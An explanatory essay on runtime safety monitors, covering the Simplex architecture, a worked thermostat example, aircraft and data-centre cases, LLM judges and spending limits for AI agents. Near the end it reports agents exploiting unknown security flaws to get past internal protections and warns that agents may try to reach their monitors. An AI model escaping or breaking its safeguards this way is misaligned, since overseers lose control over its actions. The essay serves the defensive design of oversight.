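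If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the score on the altered ones was about 62 percent, so the doctors corrected some errors but far from all. The trial was small, and its errors were planted. It also compared wrong advice with right advice, not with working alone, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI.

Supervision is weakest when a person can only approve. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that this arrangement is a design failure rather than a safeguard. He compared it to the Therac-25, whose operators had become used to dismissing error messages. His article is an opinion piece without new data, but Bainbridge's points about attention and skill support his argument.

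AI agents can also make a late takeover harder. Some software companies are considering letting agents respond first when a service breaks down and call a person only if they can't solve the problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases. He worries about the rest, in which agents try several repairs, each makes things worse, and a person then has to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. He imagines engineers fighting agents that keep repeating a failed repair. In this predicted scenario, the person would have little time and little knowledge of what led up to the alarm, much like Bainbridge's operator.

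### A simple controller behind a complex one

A safeguard can sometimes check a decision without information about how it was made. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha applied this idea in an approach he called "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the approach with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, while the other is slow and proven correct. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. When the fast program finishes, a checker goes through the list once to test whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

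A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say in advance which command is correct. The Simplex architecture, Sha's arrangement for control systems, therefore checks something easier, namely whether the system could still be brought back to safety after the command. It has three parts, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple controller that guarantees safety, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers verify the last two. In every control cycle, the following happens:

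1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The decision module, acting as a runtime monitor, works out where the system could be by the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If the simple controller could recover from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Engineers first have to calculate the region of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits. This region is smaller than the region of permitted states because physical systems have inertia. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall one metre away hasn't hit it yet, but can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to build the monitor. Engineers shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system can move between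 two checks, and the monitor switches to the simple controller as soon as the system leaves this smaller region.

### The calculation for a heating system

Suppose the fitted thermostat controls a house where heating must never take the room above 26 °C, perhaps because a baby sleeps there. With the boiler on, the room warms by at most r = 0.2 °C per minute. When the boiler goes off, the hot radiators can still warm the room by up to c = 0.8 °C. The simple controller has a single rule, which is to keep the boiler off. The monitor reads the temperature T every minute, so Δt = 1, and takes control from the network if

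T + r · Δt + c > 26

or, with these numbers, if T is above 25.0 °C. In the worst case, the room is at exactly 25.0 °C and the network keeps heating. A minute later it is at most 25.2 °C, and the monitor switches the boiler off. The radiators then add at most 0.8 °C, and the room stops at 26.0 °C.

This argument doesn't depend on any of the network's 113 parameters, so it still holds after the manufacturer retrains the network. It covers all combinations of hour and outdoor temperature, including those missing from the logs. Anyone can check it by hand, whereas the proof about the network itself needed a calculation for each of up to 6,885 regions.

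The result is only as reliable as its inputs. If strong sunshine and the boiler together can warm the room by 0.4 °C per minute, the room could reach 26.2 °C. Engineers therefore choose cautious values, although these have drawbacks too.

| Situation | Monitor takes over above |
|---|---|
| Check every minute, exact sensor | 25.0 °C |
| Check every minute, sensor may read 0.3 °C too low | 24.7 °C |
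| Check every five minutes, exact sensor | 24.2 °C |
| Check every five minutes, sensor may read 0.3 °C too low | 23.9 °C |

A network trained to save money might heat the house to 25 °C while electricity is cheap. The last monitor in the table would prevent this, even though 25 °C is within the limit. The monitor also guarantees only what it checks, so the network could leave the baby's room at 12 °C all night without triggering it, unless the engineers add a second rule for cold.

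They also have to decide when the network gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original arrangement, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. That would leave the house without heating. Returning control as soon as the temperature falls to 25.0 °C could make the system switch back and forth. A lower threshold for returning control, such as 24 °C, prevents this, just as the ordinary thermostat's two thresholds do. Phan and colleagues also use the monitor's interventions to retrain the network while it operates, so that it proposes fewer unsafe commands.

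### Aircraft and data centres

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, but with no learned part. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller was based on rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. Sha writes that the aircraft should always fly within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

The unverified controller can also be a person. Auto GCAS takes over a fighter aircraft when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the system's safe controller as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. This manoeuvre would be a poor way to fly a mission, but it only has to work in an emergency.

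Google has used a similar arrangement with neural networks to cool its data centres. Chris Gamble and Jim Gao described it in a 2018 post for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards settings for which the predictions are too uncertain and checks the rest against limits written by the data centre's operators. It then sends its choice to the local control system, which checks it against limits of its own. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the local system to its ordinary written rules.

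According to the company's own figures, the system at first used about 12 percent less energy for cooling than before, and about 30 percent less after some months. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than necessary, giving up some savings for safety. A data centre suits this approach well because temperature and pressure are easy to measure and change slowly compared with the speed of a computer, and because the old rules were already good enough to run the building.

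### When the monitor depends on learned perception

A heating monitor needs only one thermometer, but a monitor that keeps a self-driving car away from pedestrians needs their positions, which usually come from a learned vision system. If that system misses someone, the monitor has no position for that person and the car will not brake, even if the monitor's code has no errors.

The same difficulty affects a monitor meant to stop the car when it leaves its operating domain. According to the National Academies, developers would train a detector for this by collecting examples of all the ways the car could leave its domain, such as fog, snow or an unmapped road, and then choose how sensitive the detector should be. It has to notice practically all real departures without raising too many false alarms. Its test results are valid only if the collected examples resemble the departures that will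 occur in use, and nobody can check this before the car is on the road.

Rare events make it difficult to choose a detector's sensitivity. Suppose fog appears in one of every 10,000 minutes on the motorway, and the detector recognises it 99 percent of the time but also raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 clear minutes. In 10,000 minutes, it will raise about ten false alarms and one real one. If the car pulls over at every alarm, it will stop about once every 15 hours of driving, usually for no reason. If the detector alerts a person instead, that person will learn to ignore the alarms.

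A monitor that relies on a faulty sensor can itself cause an accident, as when MCAS overrode the pilots of two 737 MAX aircraft. A safeguard that can take control therefore needs at least as much checking as the system it guards.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller both run in every cycle. If they share a computer with the learned controller, an operating system crash stops all three.

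### Rules for an AI agent

For an AI agent, some limits are as easy to check as a temperature. Suppose a customer-service agent may refund up to €500 a day in total. An ordinary program keeps the day's total, R, and before each new refund of a euros it checks that

R + a ≤ 500

The check works regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model interpreted it. It has to apply to the total refunded, because twenty refunds of €50 would each pass a per-refund limit. Other requirements are harder to turn into a check.

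| Requirement | What a program can check before the action |
|---|---|
| Refund no more than €500 a day | The running total |
| Never delete customer records | Whether the account has permission to delete |
| Write only to customers with an open case | Whether the address is on a list |
| Give correct information about fares | Only statements in a fixed form, such as a price |
| Do nothing harmful | No single quantity or list covers it |

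Nobody can write the last row as a region of permitted states, because whether an action is harmful often depends on its meaning and context. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent may need to read customer records and send e-mails, but it could use those same two permissions to send one customer's record to another customer. The developer could block all e-mails after the agent has read a record, but then the agent couldn't answer most questions.

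Developers can instead ask a second language model to judge each proposed action. This judge may recognise harms that no rule lists, but it is also a learned system and can be wrong without warning. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, object that such a judge often comes from the same line of training as the first model and has the same blind spots. It may then fail on the very inputs where it is needed, as the identical backup in the UK flight-planning system did. They think an instruction to be careful is not enough, and that control over an AI system requires "a check that can refuse an action". They are describing their own company's product, which uses written rules for these checks, but their argument doesn't depend on how good the product is.

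They also report that guidance for aviation, nuclear power and space increasingly pairs learned components with independent monitors. The documents they cite range from a proposed regulation to research papers, so the direction is common, but there is not yet a single set of requirements.

Even a precise rule protects only as well as the software that enforces it. Sha requires that faults in the complex component can't damage the simple one. This is easy to ensure with the fitted thermostat, which outputs one number and can't change the monitor. An agent that can write and run programs has many more ways to reach the software around it. Hochstein notes that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections. The monitor should therefore run on a separate machine for which the agent has no password, and developers should assume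 it may try to get in anyway.

The arrangement also needs a safe action to fall back on. An operator can switch off a boiler at any time, but an agent may be halfway through a task. If a monitor stops it after it cancels a customer's flight but before it books the new one, the customer has no seat. The developer can prevent this by making the cancellation and the new booking a single step that happens either completely or not at all. The developer has to do the same for every other sequence that would be dangerous to interrupt.
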